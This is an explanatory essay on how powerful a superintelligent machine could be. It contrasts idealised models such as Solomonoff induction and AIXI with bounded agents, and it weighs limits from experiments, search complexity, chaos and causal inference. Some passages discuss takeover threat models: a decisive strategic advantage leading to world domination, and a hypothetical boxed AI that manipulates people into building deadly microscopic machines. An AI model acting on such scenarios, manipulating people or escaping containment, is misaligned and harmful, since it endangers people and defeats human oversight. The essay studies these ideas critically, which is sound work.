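# How powerful could a superintelligent machine be? Ideal and bounded models, and the origins of the belief that intelligence is decisive

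## Two ways of describing a machine smarter than people

The philosopher Nick Bostrom defines a superintelligence as an intellect that greatly exceeds human cognitive performance in virtually all domains of interest. His book *Superintelligence* (2014) made the term common among people who study the long-term effects of artificial intelligence (AI). Writers who take the prospect of such a machine seriously disagree about what it could do. Some describe a machine that is close to all-knowing and all-powerful, while others describe a physical system that runs on a finite number of chips, has to gather data, and depends on people to carry out much of what it plans. They disagree partly about facts and partly because they use the word "intelligence" for several different things.

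### One disease, two accounts of the cure

On one account, a superintelligence would find a drug for a new disease by reading everything biologists have published, building a model of the diseased cell, working out which molecule would help and what it would do to the liver, and sending the formula to a factory. A commenter under the forum post *Artificial Superintelligence is not going to magically cure all diseases* thinks something like this might be possible, because the machine might simulate biology from first principles and so get the equivalent of decades-long human trials. In *Thinkism*, an essay he first wrote around 2008, the technology writer Kevin Kelly quotes a faster version. A new AI takes over the internet's spare computing power within hours, solves protein folding in a few more hours and emails orders to a dozen laboratories. Two days later, a courier delivers proteins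 that assemble themselves into a tiny device for building more advanced devices.

Kelly quotes the story to reject it. He argues that the machine could read the same literature and still not find the answer, because nobody has done the experiments that would settle it. The machine would plan better experiments than people do, but it would then have to wait for the results, because cells metabolize slowly and studies on living things take days, months or years. Similarly, he says that physicists a thousand times smarter than today's would learn nothing new about subatomic particles without a collider. He calls the belief that thought alone solves problems "thinkism".

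Biology gives him some support. Asimov Press' *Levers for Biological Progress* considers whether the bacterium *E. coli* will make a working protein if a researcher gives it a gene from a small flowering plant. The question sounds easy, but nobody really knows the answer without trying it. Emilia Javorsky, a physician-scientist who spoke on the Future of Life Institute's *What AI Companies Get Wrong About Curing Cancer* (2026), argues that biology's complexity, poor data and badly aligned incentives hold back cancer cures more than a lack of intelligence does.

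Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, whose book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* argues that superintelligence would be fatal to humanity, are much closer to the first account, but they concede part of the second. In *Won’t AIs be limited by their ability to design and run experiments?*, a page of the book's online supplement, they compare research to a three-hour shopping trip that includes two hours on horseback. A car ten times as fast as the horse cuts the ride to twelve minutes, but the shopping still takes an hour, so the whole trip is only two and a half times as fast. Slow experiments would similarly hold back minds that think a thousand times faster than ours.

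They reply that thinking can replace many experiments. A good enough reasoner might notice that old observations already contain the answer, find a quicker test, or run many unreliable tests at once and work out what the combined results show. In the drug case, instead of sending a laboratory one order after another, it might order a single bacterium with the genes to make all the candidate drugs. They point to the Human Genome Project, which finished two years early and $300 million under budget because researchers kept improving their methods. They also point to Einstein's general relativity, which astronomers tested at the eclipse of 1919. The theory already explained an oddity in Mercury's orbit that Newton's did not, so a careful thinker need not have waited for the eclipse.

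Neither example quite settles the question about the drug. Much of the genome project's work was reading DNA, which engineers can speed up by building a better machine. A trial that measures whether patients are still alive after five years can't be sped up this way, although a clever researcher may find an earlier sign that predicts survival. Astronomers had recorded Mercury's orbit for generations before Einstein needed the figures. For a new disease, it is unclear how much of the necessary data anyone has collected.

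The answer affects whether building such a machine is worth the risk. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) compares developing superintelligence to risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise be fatal, and concludes that for people now alive, even a high probability of catastrophe is often worth accepting. How attractive that risk is depends on how soon the cures would arrive. If they required decades of trials, many of the people who took the risk would die before they benefited.

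### Faster, more numerous, or better

Bostrom divides superintelligence into three forms. The reading-group guide *Superintelligence 5* explains the idea with a baker, who can improve by baking a cake faster, making more cakes, or making better ones.

A *speed superintelligence* does what a human mind can do, but much faster. Bostrom imagines a mind that runs ten thousand times as fast as a brain, reads a book in a few seconds and writes a doctoral thesis in an afternoon. The outside world would seem very slow to it, and a cell culture that takes a week would seem to take about 190 years. The machine could do a lot of thinking in that time, but the cells would not divide any faster.

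A *collective superintelligence* consists of a large number of smaller intellects that together far outperform any existing mind or organisation across many general domains. It suits work that people can split into parts and check separately, such as screening thousands of compounds. Bostrom imagines a planet like ours with a million times the population, where 700,000 scientists of Newton's or Einstein's calibre would be alive at once.

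A *quality superintelligence* thinks at least as fast as a human and vastly better. The closest comparison is the gap between people and chimpanzees, which more time or more chimpanzees would not close. When searching for a drug, such a machine might find a mechanism that no team of human biologists would think of, however long they worked. This form of superintelligence is the hardest to reason about because nobody has observed a mind smarter than the smartest humans.

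Bostrom argues that each of the three forms of superintelligence could, given enough time, develop the technology to build the other two. They differ a good deal in what they could do directly, so it helps to know which form a writer has in mind. For example, showing that a machine thinks fast does little to show that it can have ideas people cannot.

### Ability, capability and power

*Cognitive ability* is skill at reasoning, learning and prediction, of the sort that tests and benchmarks measure. A mechanic shows it when she listens to an engine and names the faulty part. *Capability* is what an agent can bring about in given circumstances with given resources. Without the spare part, the mechanic can't get the car running this afternoon, however skilled she is at diagnosis. *Power* is control over people, resources and events from any source, including authority and trust. The owner of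 the garage may know little about engines, but he has power over the mechanic's work because he decides whose car she repairs first and whether she keeps her job.

These are easy to confuse, and the podcast host Dwarkesh Patel recounts doing so. When someone asked him what intelligence is, he answered that it is the ability to achieve your goals across a wide range of domains. The questioner asked whether that made Donald Trump the most intelligent person in the world, with Xi Jinping and Vladimir Putin close behind. Patel concluded that he had in effect defined intelligence as power, and that his definition made Stalin the most intelligent person who ever lived.

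Such a definition makes "a superintelligence would be immensely powerful" true by the meaning of the words, so we can't learn anything from that sentence about a machine that is superb at physics and programming. The forum essay *Critique of Superintelligence Part 1* argues that the biggest weakness in Bostrom's case lies in the same area, and that he says too little about what intelligence is.

Patel himself thinks power comes mostly from the authority and trust that get many people to work with you. On this view, Trump is powerful because hundreds of millions of people accept the government he heads as legitimate. One reader objected that intelligence can be a strong input to power even if charisma and appetite for risk matter too, and another asked whether someone with an IQ of 70 could become president. These are fair points, but they mostly concern the lower part of the intelligence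 scale and don't show what a gain far above the best human level would add.

### Two ends of a range

An *idealised model* of superintelligence ignores limits on the machine's computation, data or time, or treats them as too small to matter. A *bounded-agent model* describes a physical system with finite computation, data and time, and limited access to the world. Most writers fall between the two, and the same writer may lean towards one model when discussing physics and the other when discussing medicine.

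Some well-known statements describe a machine close to the ideal. Yudkowsky wrote in 2008 that a Bayesian superintelligence with a webcam would have general relativity among its hypotheses by the third frame of a falling apple. A Bayesian machine revises its probabilities by the mathematically correct rule as evidence comes in. titotal, a computational physicist, argues in *Could a superintelligence deduce general relativity from a falling apple?* that this claim is wrong or at least misleading. According to the *Superintelligence FAQ*, Shane Legg, a co-founder of the AI company DeepMind, expects superintelligent AI to be "something approaching absolute power". Bostrom's earlier claim in *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2003) is more moderate in that the machine still does research. He predicts that its superhuman efficiency at research would bring explosive progress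 in every scientific and technological field.

Hardly anyone claims that a superintelligence would be literally omniscient. In *Appreciating the Power of Intelligence*, also from their book's supplement, Yudkowsky and Soares write that "more advanced" does not mean "omniscient", and they doubt that even a superintelligence could give the exact number of hydrogen atoms in the Sun. Its estimate would be wrong, but we could not predict in which direction, a property they call relative efficiency. Yudkowsky (2016), in *Superintelligent*, also accepts that some tasks have a performance ceiling. A superintelligence cannot beat a person who plays noughts and crosses correctly, because perfect play by both sides ends in a draw.

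The current dispute is over the *returns to intelligence*, meaning how much more an agent achieves for each further gain in cognitive ability when its other resources stay fixed. If an agent with cognitive ability *I* and other resources *R* achieves *C*(*I*, *R*), the returns are the slope ∂*C*/∂*I*. People disagree about whether this slope stays steep above the human level or flattens out. The formula can't yield a number, because there is no agreed unit for *I* beyond the human range. The slope soon falls to zero in noughts and crosses but stays steep for a long way in chess. Yudkowsky and Soares note that Magnus Carlsen, the former world champion, could give most of us a rook and probably still win, because his skill would make up for the missing piece.

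Steve Newman's *Intermediate Superintelligence* (Second Thoughts), written when GPT-4 was the leading model, gives a reason to expect greater intelligence to speed up complicated work disproportionately. A weak planner may break a project into twice as many steps as necessary and take twice as long over each, so the project takes four times as long. Large projects have more than two layers of planning, and the losses multiply at every layer. But Newman also lists work that intelligence does not speed up. A crane operator can't work faster than the crane, and an AI researcher has to wait for expensive computers to finish training a model. He did not know whether a superintelligence would be three times or a thousand times as productive as people at AI development, and he thought it wise to prepare for either.

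Adding more minds may also run into limits. In the discussion under *Superintelligence 5*, one commenter claimed that the number of significant advances per scientist fell by a factor of between one thousand and ten thousand from 1800 to 2000, and blamed the way science is organised, which leaves researchers unable to read most of what their colleagues produce. Others replied that earlier scientists had taken the easy discoveries. A researcher who had worked on graphene, a sheet of carbon one atom thick, described each new experiment as far more complicated than the last. The figure is weak evidence, since the commenter gave no data in the thread and any list of great advances may favour old and famous ones. But if either explanation is right, a million extra minds would add much less than a million times the output.

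### What the decisive-intelligence view claims

The *decisive-intelligence view* is the belief that a large enough advantage in intelligence determines who controls the outcome, whatever other resources each side has, including money, armies, laboratories and legal authority. This is a stronger claim than saying that intelligence is the most useful thing to have.

Such an advantage might lead to what Bostrom calls a *decisive strategic advantage*, a lead large enough to allow complete world domination. The reference entry *Decisive strategic advantage* adds that this depends on circumstances, since a technology that would have conquered the world in the year 1000 might not be enough today. The term leaves open how anyone gains the lead, so a government with a monopoly on some weapon could in principle hold a decisive strategic advantage without being cleverer than its rivals.

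The decisive-intelligence view contains four separate claims:

1. There is much room above humans. Minds far better than ours at reasoning, learning and prediction are possible.
2. The room can be reached. Somebody can build such a mind with the data, computation and time that will actually be available.
3. Cognitive ability converts into capability. A mind that reasons far better can also bring about far more in the world.
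4. Capability converts into control. An agent that can bring about far more ends up in charge, even against people who hold more resources and do not want it to be.

A person can accept some of these claims and reject others. Kelly thinks nothing in the universe prevents a machine from being as smart as us, and that a smarter one is probable, but he disputes how quickly thought turns into results. Patel mainly doubts that capability would lead to control. He is still not reassured, because he expects automated firms to outcompete everyone else in normal capitalist ways.

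Arguments that machines could be more intelligent than humans often start from hardware. *Superintelligence 5* summarises Bostrom's points that electronic components run about ten million times faster than neurons and can exchange signals about two million times faster, and that a computer can be larger than a brain. These differences are good evidence that faster minds are possible, but less direct evidence that qualitatively better minds are.

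*Automating R&D is not sufficient for superintelligence* offers a reason to doubt that anyone can reach that level. It argues that nobody gets good at most things without practice, and that AI companies lack the data their models would need to practise. Learning more from each example would not help where no data exists. If this argument is right, a machine could become superb at AI research and still have to learn most other skills through slow and expensive use in the real world.

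Turning ability into capability, as in the example of the new disease, also requires whatever else intelligence needs to have effects, such as experiments, materials and permission. The most direct evidence would be careful estimates of how long a given AI would take to develop a given technology, but Epoch AI's *The missing half of AI futurism debates* observes that almost nobody is working on them. Any assessment therefore has to rely mostly on less direct evidence. Mathematics can establish what an agent with unlimited computation would do and what no finite agent can do. Comparisons among people, and between people and other animals, show how closely differences in ability have been associated with differences in success. Controlled experiments can test how far skill makes up for a handicap, and records of AI systems already in use show what slows them down.

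None of that evidence depends on why people came to believe that intelligence decides outcomes. Someone may have picked up the view from science fiction, or found it flattering, and it could still be true. Careful reasoning can also lead to false beliefs. But the belief's origins do affect how much weight to give agreement among the people who hold it. If a hundred researchers believe it because they all read the same few authors, their agreement is weaker evidence than a hundred independent judgements.

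## Mathematical models of an agent with unlimited computation

The idealised model of superintelligence has an exact mathematical version. In 1964 Ray Solomonoff published a method of prediction that needs unlimited computation but no knowledge of the subject. In 2000 the computer scientist Marcus Hutter extended it to an agent that acts. Nobody can build either, but theorems about them show which difficulties would remain for a machine with unlimited computation.

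### Solomonoff induction

If someone writes down 2, 4, 6, 8 and asks what comes next, most people answer 10. Shane Legg and Hutter's *Universal Intelligence* (2007) gives a polynomial that also produces 2, 4, 6, 8 but continues with 58. Both rules fit the data, but people reject the polynomial because "add two" is simpler. Solomonoff's method quantifies this preference for simplicity, known as Occam's razor.

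The method treats every computable hypothesis as a program for one fixed computer, the *reference machine*. It then works in three steps:

1. Before any data arrive, give each program a weight of 2 to the power of minus its length in bits. Each extra bit halves the weight.
2. After each observation, multiply every program's weight by the probability that the program gave to that observation. This is Bayes' rule, apart from rescaling the weights so that they add up to one.
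3. To predict the next observation, average the predictions of all the programs, using their current weights.

Suppose a lamp flashes red or green. A 10-bit program treats each flash as a fair coin toss, while a 20-bit program contains a rule that fixes every colour in advance. Their weights are 2⁻¹⁰ and 2⁻²⁰, so the odds start at 1,024 to 1 in favour of the coin toss. Each flash that fits the rule doubles the rule's odds, because the rule assigned that colour a probability of one and the coin toss assigned it one half. After ten such flashes the odds are even, and after twenty they are 1,024 to 1 in favour of the rule.

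Solomonoff proved in 1978 that the method's total error stays small. *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) gives a simple form of the result, in which *K* is the length of the shortest program that produces the sequence, and the error in each prediction is the probability the method gives to symbols other than the one that appears. Over infinitely many predictions, the errors add up to at most *K* ln 2, about 0.69*K*. The correct program starts with a weight of 2 to the power of minus *K* and keeps it, so the probability the method gives to the whole true sequence can't fall below that weight. Each time the method gives the correct symbol a probability below 1, the probability of the whole sequence falls, so this minimum limits the total error. If the source is random but computable, a similar bound applies to the squared errors.

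This guarantee is strong, but it concerns the long run. Hutter's *New Error Bounds for Solomonoff Prediction* (2001) describes it as the key justification for using the method on long sequences of low complexity. For a source with a complexity of 1,000 bits, the bound allows 693 errors, so it gives no guarantee for the first few hundred symbols.

The lamp example also hides how much computation the method needs, because it starts with only two hypotheses. If every string of bits counts as a program, there are about 2 million programs of up to 20 bits. There are about 2¹⁰⁰¹, or roughly 10³⁰¹, programs of up to 1,000 bits, which is the length of 125 characters of ordinary text. The observable universe contains something like 10⁸⁰ atoms. Some of these programs also run forever without producing anything, and no general procedure can identify them all. The method therefore needs little data but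 unlimited computation, whereas people usually have to limit computation and use more data.

### From predictor to agent

Hutter's agent, which he named AIXI, extends Solomonoff's predictor by also choosing actions. On each turn it takes an action and receives an observation and a reward between 0 and 1. Each program represents a possible world, taking the agent's actions as input and returning observations and rewards. AIXI gives shorter programs more weight, as before, and drops those that don't fit what has happened so far. It then calculates the expected total reward of every possible plan across the remaining worlds, takes the first step of the best plan, and repeats the process on the next turn.

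Legg and Hutter use a playground slide to illustrate why an agent needs to plan. The agent earns a small reward for resting at the bottom, nothing for climbing, and a much larger reward for sliding down. An agent that plans only one turn ahead never climbs, whereas AIXI plans as far ahead as its rewards extend.

They also use the same weights to define a measure of intelligence. Their informal definition is an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, and the formula is

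Υ(*π*) = Σ 2^(−*K*(*μ*)) × *V*(*π*, *μ*), summed over every *μ* in *E*.

- *π* is the agent, described by what it would do after any possible history.
- *μ* is an environment, and *E* is the set of all computable environments whose total reward never exceeds 1.
- *K*(*μ*) is the length of the shortest program that describes the environment, so simple environments count for more.
- *V*(*π*, *μ*) is the total reward that the agent can expect in that environment.
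- Υ(*π*), the weighted sum, is the agent's universal intelligence.

Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat Garry Kasparov at chess, gets a very low score because it can only play chess. The measure also avoids the problem Patel had with Stalin. All agents face the same environments with the same available actions, so an army or a high office counts as part of the environment and doesn't raise the agent's score. This makes Υ a measure of something like cognitive ability, but for the same reason we can't infer from a high score what the agent would achieve in one particular world with the resources it had there.

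Legg and Hutter say that an intelligent agent can fail where a less intelligent one succeeds. In one of their examples, a stranger lays twenty $10 notes on a table, points to each in turn and asks "Yes or no?" A player who says yes gets the note, so an intelligent player soon says yes every time. On the thirteenth round, the stranger shoots any player who says yes. A less intelligent player who hadn't noticed the pattern might have said no and survived.

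*A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports the attempt to connect intelligence with performance across many environments, but rejects Occam's razor as the reason for giving simple environments more weight.

### What the theorems prove

AIXI has the highest possible universal intelligence almost by construction, because it maximises expected reward under the same weights that the measure uses. Nobody can run AIXI, since no program can compute *K* for every environment. The measure is uncomputable for the same reason, and *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (Legg and Veness, 2011) acknowledges that this makes it hard to turn the measure into a practical test.

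Hutter also defined a version called AIXI*tl*, which considers only programs of up to *l* bits and runs each for at most *t* steps per turn. It is computable, but it has to run every such program, so the work per turn grows roughly as *t* × 2^*l*, doubling with each extra bit of program length allowed. Researchers who work on *bounded optimality* instead start with a given computer and look for the best program it can run.

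A more surprising problem is that all the weights depend on the choice of reference machine, because a program that is short in one programming language may be long in another. This hardly matters for Solomonoff's predictor, since a fixed-length translator between the languages adds only a constant to the number of errors. Leike and Hutter (2015) proved in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* that the effect on AIXI is not limited in this way.

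A reference machine can be chosen to give high weight to a world that behaves normally as long as the agent follows a certain routine, but gives zero reward forever once the agent departs from it. While AIXI keeps to the routine, this world and a harmless one produce exactly the same observations, so AIXI never gets evidence against the threat. Departing from the routine would reveal which world AIXI is in, but AIXI calculates that the risk is too great unless it expects almost no reward from the routine.

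If "almost nothing" means a thousandth of the maximum reward, the odds in favour of the threat are 1,000 to 1. Ten flashes were enough to overturn similar odds in the lamp example, but AIXI may keep these odds for its whole life because it never makes the observation that would change them. The routine can also be a poor one. If it predicts only every third bit correctly, AIXI will do worse than someone guessing by coin toss.

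With some reference machines, even an agent that does nothing scores close to the maximum for intelligence. Leike and Hutter conclude that AIXI is a relative theory of intelligence. They regard the machines that produce such results as unnatural, and a designer would be unlikely to choose one on purpose. But nobody has found a satisfactory way to define which machines are natural, so excluding the bad ones requires a judgement from outside the theory.

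Adding exploration helps. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) mentions Thompson sampling, in which the agent picks a hypothesis at random, in proportion to its probability, and acts for a while as though it were true. But Leike and Hutter discuss an exploring agent that eventually does well on average in every computable environment, and it has to take actions that it knows are very likely to be extremely damaging or dangerous. So a weaker form of Kelly's point about experiments still applies even to a machine with infinite computing power. The machine can extract all the information in its data, but it may still have to collect more, which can do harm.

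### Hutter's own reading

Hutter, who invented AIXI, draws fairly cautious conclusions from it. In *Can Intelligence Explode?* (Hutter, 2012), he observes that if one agent has the maximum score, intelligence has an upper bound. Taken at face value, that rules out an *intelligence explosion*, in which machines design better and better machines without limit.

He has some reservations about it. In a world of agents close to the bound, a tiny lead might decide who survives or holds power, much as a split second decides a race. He calls the analogy weak, and it is, because the rules of a race give everything to the winner and we don't know whether the world would. He also shows that the apparent growth of intelligence depends heavily on the choice of scale. Suppose the perfect chess program scores 1 and actual programs get steadily closer to it. If we measure them by 1/(1 − *I*) instead of *I*,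 their scores go to infinity, although the programs are improving no faster.

The theory also doesn't show where people are on the scale. Hutter sees no good argument that we are near the top, and he extrapolates from worms, dogs and humans to argue that much more intelligent machines are plausible. But he admits he can't rule out that we are already close to the best possible at achieving our goals. AIXI therefore gives only limited support to the claim that agents could be much more intelligent than people. The theory proves that a best agent exists mathematically, but not how far below it we are or how much of the gap a physical machine could close.

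### The falling apple

Yudkowsky's *That Alien Message* (2008) uses the ideal to illustrate what a machine might do. In the story, people have an average IQ of 140, and the stars begin to flicker, sending one bit per second. After about six weeks, people have received some 4 million bits, which form a picture. Ten years later a second picture arrives, and then a third. By then physicists have worked out much of the physics of the senders' five-dimensional world. The senders are slow and rather dim, and humanity eventually outwits them.

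The moral is that even Einstein made very poor use of what he saw. Yudkowsky then makes his claim about general relativity and three frames of a falling apple. He adds that the superintelligence might guess the theory from the first frame if it could see how a blade of grass bends.

He accepts that there is a limit to how much can be learned from data. One more bit can't be expected to eliminate more than half of the remaining probability, and a repetitive message carries no more information than a compressed copy. But he argues that Solomonoff induction puts the limit far above anything scientists have achieved. He would bet, though not at extreme odds, that no real superintelligence will come close to that limit. The people in his story also don't rely on pure thought. They gain access to the senders' internet, read a few physics papers, and learn a great deal from experiments the senders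 have already done.

titotal takes the passage to mean that three frames would make Newton's law of gravity a leading candidate, and that one frame of an apple and one of grass would make general relativity fairly likely. Against that claim his case is strong. Two apples falling side by side do not visibly move towards each other. The gravitational force between them is a few trillionths of a newton, and a gentle breeze pushes on each apple billions of times as hard. The video therefore looks like evidence that masses do not attract one another. To explain the fall by attraction, the machine would have to suppose that there is an enormous mass somewhere out of view. It would be simpler to suppose that everything accelerates downwards, or that the camera is on an accelerating spaceship.

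More footage would add little, because the twenty-first frame of a steady fall mostly repeats the information in the first twenty. titotal also reveals that the apple and the grass he shows his readers are computer graphics, made with software that contains neither Newton's theory of gravity nor Einstein's.

The best reply is that Yudkowsky claimed only that general relativity would be under consideration, though "perhaps not the dominant hypothesis, compared to Newtonian mechanics". This is trivially true of an ideal Solomonoff predictor before the first frame arrives, because it considers every computable hypothesis from the start, including every computable false theory of gravity. The claim is more substantial for a finite machine, which would have to find the theory among an astronomical number of alternatives. Yudkowsky thought it could because mathematicians invent structures long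 before anyone needs them, as Riemann did with the geometry that Einstein later used. That seems a fair reason to expect a very capable mind to write down the equations early. titotal also allows for this reading, but thinks what matters is whether the machine could achieve anything with what it learned from the frames.

Solomonoff's arithmetic suggests that the machine couldn't learn much from the webcam frames. Suppose that general relativity needs a program 100 bits longer than Newton's theory does. It then starts with a weight 2¹⁰⁰ times smaller. Both theories predict the same fall to within the webcam's precision, so each frame multiplies both weights by the same factor and leaves the odds unchanged. Some of Yudkowsky's defenders suggest that general relativity may be the simpler theory for a mind used to curved geometry. In that case it would start ahead, but the frames of the apple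 still wouldn't change the odds. To shift them, the machine would have to observe something on which the theories disagree, such as the orbit of Mercury.

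## Mathematical limits on agents with finite computation and data

A real machine has limited time to compute before it must act. The economist Herbert Simon saw that firms and consumers face the same limit, and he proposed studying *bounded rationality*, meaning sensible choice by agents with limited time and powers of thought. His agents usually *satisfice*, which means they take the first option they find that meets a standard set in advance, like a house seller who accepts the first offer above a certain price. In 1971 the statistician I. J. Good separated "type I" rationality, which picks the action with the best expected result as though thinking took no time or effort, from "type II" rationality, which takes that time and effort into account. A chess player with two minutes left is type II rational if she stops analysing a move once another thirty seconds would be more useful for later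 moves.

### The best program for a given machine

In *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* (1995), the computer scientists Russell and Subramanian pointed out that type II rationality requires an agent to work out which line of thought is worth pursuing, which is itself a computation and often harder than the original problem. They therefore looked for the best program instead of the best action or deliberation. A *bounded-optimal* agent runs the program *l* in *L* that maximises *V*(*l*, *M*, *E*).

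- *M* is the machine, with its fixed speed and memory.
- *L* is the set of all programs that *M* can run.
- *E* is the set of environments the agent may meet, each with a probability.
- *V* is the expected value of what happens when *M* runs *l* in those environments.

A program's value depends on what the machine does in the time allowed. A chess program that searched every line to the end of the game would choose perfect moves but run out of time, so it would score very badly. A computer with 8 megabytes of memory can hold any of about 2^(2^26) programs, a number with about 20 million digits. At least one of them gets the best expected results against a given group of grandmasters. Nobody knows which, and the definition doesn't show how to find it or how much better it would be than the programs we have.

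Russell and Subramanian could find the best program for simple tasks. In one example, a machine reads the zip codes on letters that arrive at unpredictable intervals, and it has to send each letter to a bin before the next one arrives. Slower neural networks read more accurately, but if the next letter arrives before the network finishes, the machine has to reject the current one. In a simulation with 40 networks of different speeds, the bounded-optimal program ran a quick network first, then slower ones, and used the best answer it had when time ran out. At about six letters a minute, it did about 7% better than the best single network, with no extra computing power.

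The 7% gain in the simulated sorting office shows that hardware alone doesn't determine how well an agent performs, though it provides little evidence about science or politics. Like AIXI, bounded optimality supplies a standard, but we can't learn from it how far above people a machine could be. For that we need to look at particular limits.

### Searching ahead

In *Programming a Computer for Playing Chess* (1950), Claude Shannon imagined a game between two players of unlimited intellect. They draw for colours, look at the board for a moment, and then one resigns or offers a draw. They can do this because, with perfect play, every chess position is already a win for one side or a draw.

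A computer could in principle reach the same verdict by following every line of play to its end. Shannon reckoned on about 30 legal moves in a typical position, which gives roughly 1,000 possibilities for one move by each player and 10¹²⁰ for a game of 40 moves each. A machine that examined a million lines a second would need more than 10⁹⁰ years to choose its first move. (His figures actually give about 10¹⁰⁶ years, which hardly improves matters.)

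Extra hardware adds little depth to a plain exhaustive search. If each player has 35 legal moves per turn, another common figure for chess, looking *d* single moves ahead means examining 35^*d* lines. A thousand times as much computation adds log 1,000 / log 35 ≈ 1.94 to *d*, or about two more moves, one by each player. The next thousandfold increase adds about two more.

The writer Ramez Naam has used the same kind of arithmetic to argue against the idea that an AI could become godlike almost overnight. He observes that chemists get trillions of times more computing power for their money than they did in the 1950s, yet simulating molecules is still hard. If each added particle doubles the work, a trillionfold increase in computing power lets them simulate only 40 more particles.

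The essayist Gwern replies in *Complexity no Bar to AI* that proofs of this kind of difficulty usually concern methods that must find the exact best answer even in the worst case, which few agents need to do. The travelling salesman problem, which asks for the shortest route through a list of cities, is a standard example of a problem that soon becomes intractable. Yet mathematicians have solved it exactly for 85,900 cities, and by 2007 they had found a route through 1.9 million cities within 0.05% of the shortest possible.

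Shannon's own way round the difficulty was similar. His program would look a few moves ahead and then estimate who was winning, counting a queen as 9 points, a rook as 5 and a pawn as 1, with adjustments for things like weak pawns. Programs that combine search with much better estimates now play far better than people, despite the exponential growth in the number of lines. Stafford's *Superhuman intelligence already exists* puts their ratings above 3600, while the human record is 2882. If the two sets of ratings are comparable, the standard formula gives the program about 98% of the points against a player at the human record.

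Gwern also argues that small advantages add up. A program that wins 94% of its games against Magnus Carlsen would win about 99.8% of five-game matches, because Carlsen would have to win at least three of the five games. Advantages add up this way only if the stronger player survives its losses and can play again. An agent with the same odds but only one attempt would still fail 6% of the time.

Gwern concludes that complexity theory shows, at most, that neither people nor AIs are omnipotent. *10 quick takes about AGI* similarly claims that it has no practical bearing on the limits of either. That is a little too strong, because encryption depends on such limits. An approximately correct key is useless, and nobody could try all 2¹²⁸ possible keys of 128 bits, a common length. But these limits may protect people very little, as Gwern's account of the US National Security Agency shows. The agency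 has intercepted computers in the post to plant bugs in them, stolen private keys and tapped cables, none of which requires solving the mathematical problem behind the encryption.

### Predicting a pinball

In 1814 Pierre-Simon Laplace imagined an intelligence that knew every force in nature and the position of everything at one instant. Neither the past nor the future would be uncertain to it. Heninger and Johnson (2023), in *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience*, answer that even if exact knowledge of the present would give exact knowledge of the future, approximate knowledge of the present may not give even approximate predictions. In a *chaotic* system, small errors grow exponentially. Detailed weather simulations, for example, do worse after about ten days than a guess based on historical records for the same place.

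Their essay introduces an investigation by the research group AI Impacts. The investigation's clearest example is a simplified pinball table, on which a ball bounces without friction between three round disks. Each disk has a radius *R* of 2 cm and is at least *L* = 5 cm from the others. The calculation compares two otherwise identical shots that run side by side, a tiny distance *x* apart.

1. The shots hit the curved disk at slightly different points, where the surface faces in directions that differ by an angle of at least *x*/*R*.
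2. The bounce doubles this difference, so the shots leave at an angle of at least 2*x*/*R* to each other.
3. By the time they have travelled the distance *L* to the next disk, they are at least 2*Lx*/*R* apart, which is 5*x*.

The error therefore grows at least fivefold with every bounce. If it starts at 10⁻¹⁰ metres, about the width of an atom, after 12 bounces it is at least 5¹² × 10⁻¹⁰ metres, or 2.4 cm. That is more than the radius of a disk, so a ball that should hit the middle of one might miss it. Heisenberg's uncertainty principle makes it impossible to aim much better than this, because a more exact position comes with a less exact velocity.

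Better instruments add surprisingly few bounces to what can be predicted. A player who can place the ball to within a tenth of a millimetre can foresee about three bounces. A machine with a million times the precision, which is already at the atomic limit, can foresee fewer than nine more (log 1,000,000 / log 5 ≈ 8.6). Thinking harder wouldn't help either of them, because both already know the rules that govern the ball.

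The limit that chaos places on prediction is a good argument against some stories about superintelligence. *AI Safety Arguments Affected by Chaos* (AI Impacts, 2023) describes one in which a boxed AI says something that slightly changes your tone of voice with the next person you meet. This sets off a chain of events that no human could follow and that ends with factories building deadly microscopic machines. No intelligence could plan such a chain, because at several points a tiny uncertainty would grow until it changed what happened next. AI Impacts adds that few people's worries about AI depend on such a story.

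The same investigation applies the argument to brains. Where neurons behave chaotically, errors typically grow large in under a second, so even the most accurate physically possible copy of your brain would soon stop matching what you do. A machine therefore could not choose its words by testing them on a perfect simulation of you. But parts of the brain are not chaotic, and human behaviour is often predictable in broad terms. Salespeople and confidence tricksters persuade people without simulating their brains. The result rules out one route to perfect manipulation but does not settle how good an imperfect manipulator could become.

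Pinball experts get around the chaos in a similar way. They catch the ball on a flipper, steady it, and aim for a ramp that scores many points and returns the ball to the flippers. They score most of their points in the parts of the table where they can predict what the ball will do. AI Impacts suspects that designers added ramps that release extra balls to make the game unpredictable again.

An agent can also correct errors as they arise. Suppose a machine could nudge the ball back to within a tenth of a millimetre of the planned path after every bounce. The error would grow to about half a millimetre before the next nudge, and the machine could keep the ball between the disks for thousands of bounces without predicting more than one bounce ahead. Gwern quotes a remark usually attributed to the mathematician John von Neumann: "All processes that are unstable we shall control." Sailors and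 pilots make similar corrections whenever they adjust to the wind.

But feedback requires the machine to see the ball and touch it after every bounce. If it loses contact, the error starts growing fivefold again. A plan that needs constant correction is also easier to notice and interrupt than one that needs a single push, and people may be making their own corrections.

The argument that chaos would prevent a superintelligence from doing much has a further problem. Humans live with the same chaos, yet they have built cities and travelled to the Moon by finding parts of the world that are regular enough to plan around. Chaos would keep a machine at our level only if we had already found nearly all of those parts, and nothing in the mathematics suggests that we have.

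### Telling cause from effect

A machine with plenty of data may still be unable to tell what causes what. Suppose that half the people in a large study have a certain illness, and that a blood protein is high in 80% of the sick people and 20% of the healthy ones. Perhaps the protein causes the illness. Perhaps the illness raises the protein. With suitable probabilities, the two explanations predict exactly the same results:

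| | Protein causes illness | Illness raises protein |
|---|---|---|
| High protein and ill | 40% | 40% |
| High protein and healthy | 10% | 10% |
| Low protein and ill | 10% | 10% |
| Low protein and healthy | 40% | 40% |
| Ill, if a drug keeps everyone's protein low from the start | 20% | 50% |

Measuring another million people in the same way would not change the odds between the explanations, even for AIXI. But if the protein does cause the illness, each person treated with the drug supplies about 0.28 bits of evidence on average, so around 36 people are enough to move the odds by a factor of 1,000.

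*On the Dynamics of Observation and Semantics* (Li, 2026) builds a speculative theory of meaning on the related idea that two observations have the same meaning for an agent with finite resources if nothing the agent could do would reveal a difference in their effects.

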